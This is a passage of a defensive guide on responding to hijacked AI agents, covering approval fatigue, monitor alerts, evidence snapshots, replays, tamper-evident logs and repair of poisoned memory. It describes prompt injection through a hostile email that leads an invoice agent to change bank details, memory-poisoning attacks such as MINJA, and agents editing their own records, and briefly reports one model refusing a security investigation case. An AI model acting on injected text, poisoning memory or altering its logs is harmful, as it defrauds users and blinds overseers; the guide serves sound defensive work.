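Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. People can have a high approval rate even if they read every request. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests. To judge reviewers, a company needs to know how often they approve dangerous requests, which the experiment measured.

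Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is probably right. A plan usually comes before the work begins and describes it in terms the user cares about, whereas a permission request may show only a shell command in the middle of a long task.

But many rejections of plans have nothing to do with safety. A user may want a different design, or remember a requirement only after seeing the plan. The 39% figure therefore doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step. Anthropic could test this by repeating its experiment with a dangerous step inserted into a plan. Approval also doesn't stop an agent from later departing from the plan, so the software still has to compare the agent's actions with it.

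People who get too many approval requests may also stop them from appearing. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely.

Anthropic's usage data, as Resilient Cyber summarises it, suggests that users move from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in as they gain experience, so automatic approval isn't simply carelessness. People with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This way of supervising is close to alert-only operation,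 and it works only when the harm is slow enough for the user to notice and react.

Security analysts have long had a similar problem, known as *alert fatigue*. Like the industrial operators that Axelsson mentions, they can lose faith in alarms that are often false. A fatigued analyst may ignore an alert, which leaves the agent running, and nobody may notice. When the agent has to wait for approval, a fatigued person may approve carelessly because that is the quickest way to get it working again.

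### Writing a request that someone can answer

A company can reduce fatigue by asking people less often, for instance by using the two-threshold rule to refer only uncertain cases to them. The invoice company could also combine related decisions, so that a clerk approves one list of 20 payments instead of 20 separate requests. Unusual payments should be at the top of the list, or the clerk may approve it as automatically as the separate requests.

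The request should be a specific question that the reviewer can answer. At step 41, "Allow the agent to update the supplier record?" gives an employee almost no information. A better request would be "The agent is trying to replace this supplier's account ending 4471 with one ending 9020. Has the supplier confirmed the change by phone?" The employee can check whether a call took place without having to judge whether an AI agent is behaving suspiciously.

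The question sent to the reviewer should include the evidence. In the invoice case, this means the user's original instruction, the old and new account numbers, the email they came from and the scanner's alert on that email. The software should assemble these from its records, because if the agent writes the explanation, an injection can influence what the reviewer reads. For the same reason, the software should label any quotation from the email as coming from a suspicious source.

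OpenAI's alerts to developers contain much less. The first message contains only an identifier, which the developer's software uses to retrieve the details. Those details may not include a reason for the alert, and any reason given is only a general category. Developers therefore have to match the alert with their own records before a reviewer can understand it. If they leave this to the reviewer, triage takes longer and an agent that is still running does more harm.

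The reviewer also needs the authority and the means to carry out the decision. An accounts clerk can say whether the supplier phoned but may not be able to stop the agent. If the clerk has to find someone who can, the search adds to the time to act. The company should name that person in advance, along with a substitute for when they are away. Passing an alert to three teams at once, as OpenAI does, makes someone more likely to see it. But each team may assume that another is dealing with it, so one named person should make the decision.

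The request should include what will happen if nobody answers. For the bank details, it could read, "If nobody confirms the change by 5 p.m., the software will refuse it and keep the invoice on hold." The software can do this without anyone's help. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also had a default, but people had to pause the run once the automatic stop had failed. A backup timer, separate from the monitor's own stop, would have paused the run when that stop failed.

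Whether to pause a running agent by default depends on how likely the alert is to be true. Suppose a hijacked invoice agent does $600 of harm an hour, and pausing a harmless one costs $20 an hour. If restarting costs nothing, the company should pause the agent when the probability of harm exceeds 20 / 620, or about 3.2%. With the scanner's alert alone, the probability is 0.94%, so the agent should keep working while someone investigates. With both alerts, the probability is about 66%, so the company should pause the agent.

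A large training run may take hours to resume, which gives the operator a reason to wait briefly before pausing it. A delay of 30 minutes makes sense if reviewers can usually clear a false alert in that time and the run can't do much damage while they work. If nobody is available to clear the alert, as may happen at night, the delay adds risk without any benefit.

A company can test its reviewers much as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that will never run and recording their answers. The tests should be rare enough that reviewers don't start treating every strange request as an exercise. The results would also show whether reviewers do worse late in a shift. If they do, the company could shorten shifts or rotate staff.

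### Asking the user or the security team

In most cases of overreach, it is better to alert the user than a security analyst, because the user knows what they asked the agent to do. If a coding agent tries to delete old branches, its user can often say at once whether they intended that, while an analyst would have to ask.

Users are less able to recognise an attack. They may never have seen the hidden instructions, and they want the task finished. They also see only their own session, whereas a security team can check whether the same email has reached other agents and can revoke access to the payment system. If the user's account may have been stolen, a question sent to it could reach the attacker instead. However, the security team doesn't know the details of the work and may take longer to reply, especially if it handles alerts from the whole company.

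OpenAI uses both approaches. Its July monitor asks the user, who knows what the session was for. Staff teams receive alerts about training runs, which have no user to ask. For its commercial products, owners of eligible company workspaces can send alerts to their own security systems, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution*. OpenAI tells people with personal accounts to follow the instructions in the product.

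At step 41, the company should ask the clerk who started the session to find out whether the supplier confirmed the new account, and ask the security team to examine the email and look for copies in other inboxes. The clerk's approval shouldn't override the security team's decision to keep the agent paused, because the email could contain hidden instructions about something else even if the new account is genuine.

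### What monitoring costs

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored", meaning the computing power used to produce the model output that the monitor covers. The percentage varies considerably between types of training and evaluation. At the time, OpenAI required this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It also required the monitoring whenever Astra, a more powerful model that was then unreleased, ran with tools.

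The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass this cost on to customers and hasn't said what share of its computing it monitors. If the monitor covered a quarter of OpenAI's inference, for example, the 20% increase would add about 5% to total inference compute.

The system keeps the cost down by working in stages. Simple classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. The invoice company couldn't copy this without access to its model's internal activity, so its costs might be quite different. Anthropic says that auto mode's classifier needs only a few extra tokens for each tool call, and the company has stopped charging Claude Code users on several plans for those tokens.

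For a small company, the staff time spent reviewing alerts may cost far more than computing. Suppose the invoice company runs 2,000 sessions a month and spends $1,000 on the model. At OpenAI's 20%, monitoring every session would cost $200 a month, which preventing one $5,000 loss every 25 months would cover. But if the monitor checks 41 steps per session and wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, about 680 harmless sessions a month will raise at least one alert. At $10 per review, those sessions would cost about $6,800 a month to review. Doubling the monitoring budget to $400 a month would therefore save money if the better monitor prevented more than 20 of those reviews.

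## Saving the agent's state as evidence

After the software refuses the change of bank details at step 41, the email is still in the invoice agent's context and the note from step 30 is still in its memory. If the company resets or stops the agent straight away, it may lose the best evidence of whether the email caused the attempt. Copying the context and memory first avoids this, but a hijacked agent may do more harm in the meantime.

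### Logs, traces, snapshots and checkpoints

These four kinds of record overlap, but they help with different questions.

| Record | Contents | A question it can help with |
|---|---|---|
| **Log** | Separate events with their times | When did the agent try to change the bank details? |
| **Trace** | The steps of one session in order, with their results | Did the agent open the email before it wrote the note? |
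| **Snapshot** | The agent's state at one moment, kept as evidence | What was in the context and memory at step 41? |
| **Checkpoint** | A saved state from which the software can resume | Can the agent continue from step 21? |

One saved file can be both a snapshot and a checkpoint. But resuming an agent changes its state, so an investigator should keep the original unchanged and experiment on a copy. A checkpoint may also omit data the agent doesn't need in order to resume, such as the detector's scores.

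### What to save

The most useful item to save is the agent's exact context at the step that raised the alert, but some agent software doesn't keep it. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, by comparing copies of its disk before and after each action. The copies contained conversations, tool calls, memory files, scheduled tasks and login credentials, but not the exact context. An investigator can approximate the context from the other files, although the user may have edited some of them since.

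| What else to save | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| System instructions and tool descriptions | To know what the agent was supposed to do and could do |
| Retrieved documents in their original form | To find hidden text, or text that the source has since changed |
| Memory, with the time of each change | To find notes that derive from the email |
| Tool calls and results, in order | To establish what the agent changed or sent |
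| Pending actions, including work passed to other agents | To find what may still happen after the agent stops |
| Permissions and account identity | To work out what else the agent could have reached |
| Versions and settings of the model and software | To replay the session under similar conditions |
| The detector's score, threshold, version and input | To check whether the alert was false |

Investigators also need the links between these items. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 64 saved sessions from AgentDojo's simulated bank. The agents had cited their sources with labels such as "in-3", and the researchers compared results with and without the table that matched each label to a record. In 28 cases, nobody could identify the cited source without the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named one anyway in 26 of them, and 22 of its answers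 were correct guesses. With the table, it gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28. A simple matching program made no errors in either condition, because it declined to answer when the table was missing. An export that drops such a table can leave investigators with a plausible account that they can't verify.

### Collecting what disappears first

An operator can collect this evidence in four main ways. The agent's own software can export the context, memory and pending calls as text, which is quick but covers only what its developers thought to include. The operator can also pause the agent's container (the isolated environment in which its programs run) and copy everything in it, including the programs' working memory. A third option is to copy only the disk, which captures files but not what the programs were doing. The operator can also request logs from the model vendor, the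 connected services and the login system.

A container copy has to capture running programs and files at the same moment, or a program's memory may refer to a file that has since changed. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves the running programs with CRIU and the files with ZFS. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that saving the state of two existing agent environments takes about 0.8 and 1.1 seconds, during which the agent can't proceed.

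*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, an internet standards document by Brezinski and Killalea (2002), advises collecting the most short-lived evidence first. Its order runs from the processor's registers through working memory, temporary files and disks to remote logs and archives. For an agent, a similar order would be:

| Order | Evidence | When it may disappear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Program memory, open connections and calls in progress | Within moments, or when the program ends |
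| 2 | The exact context | At the next step, unless the software records it |
| 3 | Temporary files and the container's own disk | When the operator removes the container |
| 4 | Short-lived local logs | Within hours or days |
| 5 | Saved conversations, memory files and settings | When the agent or a user changes them |
| 6 | Vendor, service and login records | On each provider's own schedule |

Investigators may accidentally destroy runtime logs (fourth row) by restarting the agent, because OpenClaw deletes those older than 24 hours when it starts. These logs can include the list of tools available to the model, which the saved conversations don't reliably preserve.

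Brezinski and Killalea also say to collect evidence before analysing it. At step 41, the software should save the context before anyone debates whether the email was an attack.

### What the company can't save from a hosted model

If a vendor runs the model on its own servers, the company using it can't copy the model's parameters or its internal activity during the session. The company can record the model's name and settings, but the vendor may later change or retire that version.

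The model's reasoning is often unavailable as well. Gruber and Hilgert report that providers of leading models return summaries or encrypted data instead of the full reasoning text. Citing earlier research, they note that even a readable account may leave out what influenced the answer. If the invoice agent's summary doesn't mention the email, that is only weak evidence that the email had no effect.

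The company can still save everything it sent to the vendor and received in return. It should also promptly ask the vendor to keep the vendor's records of the session.

### Saving first or stopping first

Brezinski and Killalea tell responders not to shut a machine down until they have collected the evidence. But they also say to "remove external avenues for change" before collecting it, so their advice doesn't require letting an attack continue. Pausing the agent can both preserve evidence and stop the attack, if the agent's own programs are doing the harm.

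Suppose a hijacked agent is sending 60,000 supplier records to an outside server at 100 records a second, and an alert arrives after it has sent 12,000.

| Response | Further records sent | Evidence saved |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the disk for five minutes, then stop the agent | 30,000 | Files, some of which change during the copying |
| Stop the agent immediately | Almost none | Files and outside logs, but not program memory |
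| Take a snapshot that lets the agent resume, then stop it a minute later | 6,000 | Files and program memory |
| Pause the agent, copy everything, then stop it | Almost none | Files and program memory |
| Pause the agent while a cloud service makes the transfer | 48,000 | Files and program memory |

The mistake in the third row is easy to make. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how the snapshot function works in E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated environments. The function pauses the environment briefly and then resumes it. This is convenient for routine backups, but during a data theft the company needs the environment to stay paused until somebody resumes it.

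In the last row, the agent has asked a cloud service to copy the records, and the service no longer needs the agent, so stopping the agent wouldn't help either. The company has to cancel the job or cut off its access at the service. The same applies to queued emails, scheduled tasks and credentials that the agent has passed to another program. The responder should deal with these as soon as the agent has paused. Copying the agent's saved state can wait, since that state won't change in the meantime.

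Brezinski and Killalea warn that some malicious programs wipe evidence when they are disconnected from the network. Pausing every program in the container before disconnecting it prevents those programs from doing this, though a program running elsewhere may still react.

On systems that cannot pause an agent, saving its state before stopping it lets the harm continue. If the agent steals 100 records per second and each one costs the company $1, a one-second text export costs $100 and a five-minute disk copy costs $30,000. The export is probably worth it, but the disk copy is only worth it if the disk contains something extremely valuable, and most of the disk will usually still be there after the agent stops. It is better to record each context and tool call outside the container as the agent works, so that an emergency stop destroys very little evidence.

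A pause also suits uncertain alerts, because the company can resume the agent if the alert was false. Some connections may time out during the pause, but the agent will usually lose less work than it would in a shutdown.

### Why a replay may go differently

An agent restarted from a snapshot may not repeat what it did. Gruber and Hilgert give three reasons: the model's output is partly random, the software may assemble a slightly different context, and outside services may return different results. When they repeated one request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of regular duties. An investigator who expected only one of these traces could miss the other.

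Setting a hosted model's "temperature" to zero is supposed to remove randomness, but it doesn't guarantee the same answer to the same input. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that the answer can vary with how the vendor's computers group requests and round numbers.

A replay can also differ from the original run when no model is involved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states from a test environment where tools failed at random, and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed every difference.

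Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend comparing a restored copy with the original run. However, the final task result was the same in every case, and they didn't test how much differences from the original run would affect an agent that uses a model.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found similar gaps when they re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed sessions in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. With the original settings, 42 sessions matched on printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised the number to 68. Most of the mismatched sessions under the original settings differed only in printed text about login tokens. When Liu and Lu ignored printed output,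 66 sessions matched with the original settings and 70 with the resets.

In one session, two replays passed every check but stored different password reset codes, because their random number generators were at different points. Both replays had returned identical responses to the reset request. This difference might not matter to an investigator studying a payment, but it would if the agent later used the code.

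### What repeated replays can show

Replaying a session many times can show how often the agent acts in a certain way under different conditions. Suppose the company replays the invoice session 20 times with the email and 20 times without it. If the agent tries to change the bank details in 14 of the replays with the email and one of those without it, the email probably made the difference. If the counts are 14 and 13, the agent was probably overreaching on its own.

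The replay should begin just before step 22. By step 41, the agent has already written a note and sent a message that the email may have influenced, so deleting only the email would leave some of its effects in place. More generally, Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that changing the history at a late step measures only the direct effect of what the agent sees there, so measuring the whole effect of an earlier event requires starting before that event. A snapshot from step 41 may not be enough to do this, which is another reason to record every step.

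In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used repeated replays to test whether models could find the mistakes in 62 failed office tasks. They restored the state before a chosen step, replaced one action and let the agent continue, five times in all. They then did the same with the agent's original action, because an agent may succeed on another attempt without any correction. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the original actions.

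Canale and Soulis could restore each state exactly because their simulated office always responds to an action in the same way. They also selected failures that happened repeatedly, but a real incident may be much rarer. If the agent attempts the bank change in 5% of runs, the company has a 36% chance of not seeing it in 20 replays and would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Repeated replays can also help locate the decision that led to the harm. Shah gives the example of a support agent that reads a planted instruction, decides to give a refund and issues it at the next step. In his method, the model remakes each decision many times to find the last step at which doing so still changes the outcome. Testing only early steps could mislead, since a new choice there also changes everything after it. Shah validated the method only on artificial cases with known answers, and it doesn't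 cover tools with real side effects.

The invoice company must make sure a replay doesn't pay anyone or send another email. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a method that feeds recorded results back to the agent up to a chosen point and stops if the agent makes a call that doesn't match the record. After the chosen point, the agent runs live, so the company would have to connect it to simulated tools.

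### Tracing an attack to its source

A trace may show which kind of step went wrong without identifying the document responsible. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) gives the example of GPT-Researcher, an application that had produced a report containing false information. The trace ruled out an invented answer and altered web pages, so the likely cause was a poisoned file in the user's document collection. But the trace didn't show which part of the program had read the file. Even after the researchers used the logs to narrow the search, 1,518 function calls remained as candidates.

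Cai and colleagues' tool, Origin, links kinds of agent activity to the parts of the source code that carry them out. It correctly identified where the attack entered in all eight incidents they studied, across five applications. But Origin works on applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, and the study excludes agents in which the model chooses the next step. For such an agent, the company would do better to record the identity of each document as the agent reads it.

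### How well AI agents investigate a compromised disk

AI agents can help examine the saved evidence. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked 10 cloud computers, then gave 23 models copies of the disks, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. The models had to describe the intrusion and plan the repairs. Only 30–40% of the actions in the attacks could trigger an alert, so the models had to find the rest on the disk.

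| Model | Detection score | Repair planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |

No model found and planned repairs for everything on any of the computers. Opus 4.7's scores cover only nine computers because it refused to work on a case involving a self-spreading malicious package. The models averaged 75.4% for detecting things such as malicious files and processes, but only 58.8% for detecting the methods attackers use to get back in later. Their repair plans often began well, for instance by ending a malicious process, but omitted steps such as replacing stolen credentials.

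The three models that graded the reports were also among those tested, so small differences between scores may not mean much. Newer models may do better. Wang and colleagues tested investigations of ordinary cloud servers, not of hijacked agents. Still, the results are a reason not to declare a system clean just because an AI investigator found nothing more.

If the invoice company uses an agent to investigate, that agent will read the same hostile email. It should work on a copy of the evidence and have no access to payments, outgoing email or the original files.

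### Records that the agent can't alter

OpenClaw keeps records of its conversations in the user's home directory, where an agent with permission to run commands may be able to edit them. Gruber and Hilgert suggest comparing these records with the runtime logs, because a tool call that appears only in the logs may be a sign of tampering. The comparison is possible only while the logs still exist.

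A common way to detect tampering with a log is a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so *aiAuthZ* (2026) recommends storing the latest one in an outside system that doesn't allow changes. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that adds a digital signature and a trusted timestamp to the record of an entire session.

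Making a log tamper-evident doesn't help if an event never reached it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while comparison with a log kept outside the software detected all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) likewise says that its tamper-evident log protects recorded events but doesn't guarantee that every event gets recorded.

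The invoice company should therefore send all tool calls through a gateway outside the container and record them there. The agent shouldn't have permission to change or delete those records. The gateway won't record anything that goes around it, such as a script that opens its own network connection, so the company has to block those routes too.

People can also damage evidence. Brezinski and Killalea recommend recording who collected each item, who handled it and when it changed hands. The company should also hash each snapshot when taking it, so that an investigator can later check that the snapshot hasn't changed.

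### What the copies cost

Most snapshots will be of harmless sessions, about 680 a month at the earlier rate of false alerts. Saving a 4-gigabyte container copy for each would add about 2.7 terabytes a month, while one-megabyte text exports would add less than a gigabyte. At about a second per container copy, the pauses would total only 12 minutes a month.

Security is probably a bigger problem than disk space. If the company keeps the copies for three months, it will have about 2,000 of them, containing suppliers' bank details, employees' messages and possibly working passwords. Anyone who steals the collection gets all of this. Copies of a container may also be able to run. An E2B snapshot can start several new environments and has no default expiry date, so a forgotten copy of a hijacked agent could later start running again, perhaps with credentials that still work.

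Brezinski and Killalea advise responders to collect too much rather than too little when in doubt, but not to collect private data from places they wouldn't normally look unless there is sufficient sign of a real incident. A weak alert is poor grounds for copying an employee's whole mailbox. The company could save a text export of the session in response to a weak alert, and save the container only when the evidence is stronger.

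The earlier threshold rule leads to the same answer under plausible figures. Suppose an export costs $1 if the alert is false and saves a net $200 if it is true, because the investigation goes faster and finds more. The export is then worth making when the probability of a true alert exceeds 0.5%, so the scanner's 0.94% is enough. If a full copy costs another $4 and saves another $100, the company should wait to make one until the probability exceeds 3.8%, which happens once both checks on the email raise alerts.

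Where possible, the company should save the name of a credential instead of the credential itself. A copy of program memory will often contain the credential anyway, so the company should encrypt these copies and limit who can open them. After a real attack, it should also replace any credentials the copies contain.

It should also set a deletion date for each copy when making it, and delete copies from a false alert as soon as a reviewer clears the alert, unless it has a legal duty to keep them. After a real incident, it may have to suspend deletion for the relevant session. Deleting entries from a hash chain would normally break the chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* avoids this by erasing the encrypted contents of old entries while keeping their hashes. An investigator can then still verify that the agent made a particular request and whether the system allowed it, but can no longer read the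 supplier's details.

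## Resetting context and memory

Once the invoice company has saved a copy of the session, it can try to remove the hostile email's influence and let the agent continue. By step 41, the email may have affected the agent's reasoning, a note in its memory and a message to a supplier. A reset that removes too little may leave the agent following the attacker's plan, while one that removes too much discards good work and may cause the agent to repeat messages or payments.

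### Five levels of reset

| Level | What it removes | What it leaves behind | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delete one item** | One text in the context | Reasoning, summaries and notes that drew on the text | The email goes, but the 19 steps after it stay |
| **Return to a checkpoint** | Everything in the context since an earlier step | Memory and files, unless the checkpoint covers them | Going back to the state after step 21 discards 20 steps |
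| **Start a new session** | The whole context | Memory, files, stored instructions and tools | All 41 steps go |
| **Roll back memory** | Some or all stored notes | The current context, and copies of the notes elsewhere | The note from step 30 goes, perhaps with good notes |
| **Rebuild from trusted copies** | Altered instructions, tools and retrieval indexes (searchable stores of documents) | Effects outside the agent, and any fault in the copies | Needed only if the agent could have changed these |

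Deleting only the email is the least thorough option. If the agent wrote "I should update this supplier's account" at step 24, that sentence stays in the context, and the model will treat it as its own plan. Going back to step 21 or starting a new session removes the sentence, but the note from step 30 and the message from step 35 remain.

Files, like memory, can outlast a reset. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that resetting an agent's message history doesn't undo anything the agent has already written to its environment. If the invoice agent saved the new account number in a spreadsheet, the agent could read it again in a fresh session.

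The company will usually have to combine levels. Here it would withhold the email, restore the agent to its state after step 21 and delete the note. A rebuild would make sense if the agent could install its own tools or edit its standing instructions. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that replacing the model doesn't remove a malicious add-on.

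### Finding the last clean state

The last clean state is the one just before the hostile text arrived, which may be long before the alert. To find it, the company needs a record of where each piece of text came from and which later items depended on it.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a record to repair an agent misled by a faulty memory. The agent's software records which memories, tool results and messages each claim or plan relied on, and which step wrote each memory. The repair program follows these links forward from the faulty memory and marks everything it reaches. It then unmarks any item that also rests on good evidence from elsewhere. Finally, it deletes the faulty memory and reruns only the affected steps that the final answer needs.

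If the invoice agent entered an invoice total at step 33 and cited both the email and a genuine purchase order, the program would keep that entry. If the note from step 30 cited only the email, the program would treat the note as unsupported.

The check for good evidence passes an item if one good source supports any part of it, so a note containing a genuine invoice total and a fraudulent account number could survive. Citations also miss some of what influences the agent. A model reads its whole context at every step, so the email could affect step 31 even if the agent cited nothing from it.

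Following citations is reasonable when the fault is a wrong fact. But an injection may have changed the agent's goal, so it is safer to treat everything after step 22 in that session as suspect. The citations are still useful for finding what left the session, such as the note, the message and any files.

Sometimes the company knows that the agent did something harmful but not which memory caused it. *MemAudit* (2026) ranks stored memories by how much each contributed to the harmful result and whether it looks out of place among the others. The operator then removes the highest-ranked ones. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an adapted version removed only 31% of the faulty memories, even though it could consult the benchmark's own answer checks.

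### Summaries and shared memory

When a session grows long, agent software often replaces older text with a summary. If the first 30 steps include an email with a fraudulent account number, the summary may repeat the number without recording that it came from the email. The software could record that the summary depends on all 30 steps, but then one bad email makes the entire summary suspect. It is better to write a new summary from the original text without the email, which is possible only if the company kept that text.

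A summary can also create a fault by leaving something out. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier document in which an attacker has planted a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the procedure without the end date. On 13 July, it follows the procedure as if it were permanent and pays an invoice to an obsolete account. A search of the agent's memory for suspicious language would probably not flag the stored procedure.

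Shared memory makes tracing harder because other agents may already have used the note. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) separately measures whether a poisoned item enters an agent's prompt, how many other agents receive it, and whether it survives a period of disuse. An item that no agent has used yet can still cause harm later. If five agents have read the invoice agent's note, the company has to check what each wrote afterwards.

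Compromised agents can also poison an agent again after it is reset. Matsuoka gives a hypothetical example with two kinds of agent. On average, each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other of its own kind, but agents of each kind also compromise the other. Together, these effects multiply the number of compromised agents by about 1.09 each round, so it keeps growing. Isolating the agents and limiting what persists reduces the multiplier to 0.38, and the spread dies out. The numbers are assumptions, but the example shows why resetting one agent at a time may fail. The company should stop all writing to the shared memory and clean it before restarting the agents that use it.

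### How often to save a checkpoint

An agent can return only to a state that its software saved or can reconstruct. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint of an agent's files, memory and position in the session every few steps. Because each checkpoint includes memory, restoring a checkpoint also removes notes the agent has written since it was saved.

When the system confirms an attack, it restores the most recent checkpoint. This works if it detects the attack within a few steps. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the invoice agent's most recent checkpoint at step 41 would be from step 40 and would contain both the email and the note. The company would need the checkpoint from step 20 and would have to repeat one clean step as well as the 20 suspect ones. The company therefore has to keep old checkpoints for at least as long as an attack might go unnoticed, which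 could be months for memory.

More frequent checkpoints mean less repeated work but more storage and more pauses. Let s be the cost of saving a checkpoint, q the chance at each step of having to return to one, and w the cost of repeating a step. With a checkpoint every n steps, a return costs an average of (n − 1)/2 clean steps, so the total cost per step is

s/n + qw(n − 1)/2.

This is lowest when n = √(2s/qw).

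Suppose the company has to go back to a saved state once in 5,000 steps and repeating a step costs 5 cents. If saving the text of a session costs a hundredth of a cent, the best interval between saves is four or five steps. If copying the whole container costs one cent, the best interval between copies is about 45 steps, or roughly one invoice session. The company could therefore save the text often and copy the container rarely, with an extra copy before any step that changes many files.

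### How poisoned memory outlasts a session

*Memory poisoning* means getting an agent to store something that will mislead it later. The attacker doesn't need direct access to the memory. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published under the standards body OASIS, describes MINJA, an attack in which an attacker uses ordinary-looking requests to make an agent write misleading records. The agent later retrieves those records as examples when it answers another user. In one of the framework's cases, a medical agent stored false reasoning about a patient's treatment and later repeated it.

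*MemSecBench* tests the whole sequence with 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. First, an agent meets planted content during an ordinary task. In a later session, it gets a harmless task to which the stored content might be relevant. In a separate copy of the poisoned state, the researchers ask the agent to repair its memory.

On average, the planted content persisted in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% of all cases it caused the harm the researchers had defined. These rates apply to content that has already reached the agent, so they don't predict how often a company will be attacked. But they mean that an alert at step 22 remains relevant after the session ends.

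Agents often damaged good memories when they repaired poisoned ones. They removed or neutralised the bad content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. A test that checked only whether the bad content was gone would have greatly overstated the repairs' success.

Results varied widely between combinations. With GPT-5.5 and a memory system called A-MEM, agents repaired 93% of poisoned cases in OpenClaw but 24% in Hermes, another agent program. A company therefore can't assume that a repair rate published for its model or memory system will apply to its own agents. Chen and colleagues ran each case once and gave every agent the same general request without identifying the bad memory, so an operator who can point to the note from step 30 has an easier task.

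### Experiments on memory repair

Wang and colleagues tested that easier task by giving each repair method the faulty memories to fix. Their 150 cases covered shopping, travel and customer support. Some of the faulty memories were poisoned, while others were out of date, belonged to another user or came from a bad summary. After each repair, the researchers checked whether the agent could give the right answer, then asked again in a new session with the repaired memory.

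| Method | Right answer after repair | Failed again, among those repaired | Right both times | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Have a language model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow dependencies and rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
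| Follow dependencies and rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Selective rerunning, the method Wang and colleagues propose, produced the most right answers immediately after repair. But the fourth column, which is calculated from the two before it, shows that judging by language model held up slightly better when the question was asked again, and rerunning nearly every step held up best. Rerunning nearly every step needed about four times as many model calls as selective rerunning, but at 5 cents a call the difference is less than a dollar per incident. That is worth paying for an agent that handles payments, provided the rerun can't make any payments itself.

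Erasing all memory did badly because the agent often needed memories that weren't faulty to answer correctly. In a further 50 cases, most with several faulty memories, the agent answered correctly only 6% of the time after a full erase, compared with 68% after selective rerunning.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about notes that an agent derives from a bad source. In the main test, the selective method examined 143 derived memories, 141 of which had other support, and set none aside. The gains came mainly from deleting the known faults and rerunning the steps that produced them. The results in the table also come from single runs with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

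*memorywire* (2026) reports a smaller test in which the repair program has to identify the bad memories itself. The test uses 30 poisoned entries and scores each method on removing the poison, keeping useful memories and preventing the poison from returning, combined into one number. Doing nothing and erasing everything both score zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of seven methods. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because most of the entries were plausible false statements. The same author built the software and the test, so the exact scores call for some caution, but a false account number would plausibly be easier to recognise by its source than by its wording.

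This works at the invoice company only if the software records the email's source as the note's source too. If it records only that the invoice agent wrote the note, deleting entries from untrusted sources won't remove the note.

In the *memorywire* test, every automatic method that spared the rest of the memory failed when the bad instruction was part of an otherwise genuine note from a trusted source. Deleting the note would have destroyed the genuine information too, so the repair tool sets such notes aside for a person to review. Setting a note aside is also a sensible response to a weak alert, since the agent can't use the note in the meantime and the company can restore it.

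*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a gradual alternative, in which suspicious memories weaken over time while harmless ones grow stronger. This could suit a note about a supplier's preferred greeting, but it is a poor fit for an account number, because retrieving the wrong number even once can cause harm.

### The playbook for memory injection

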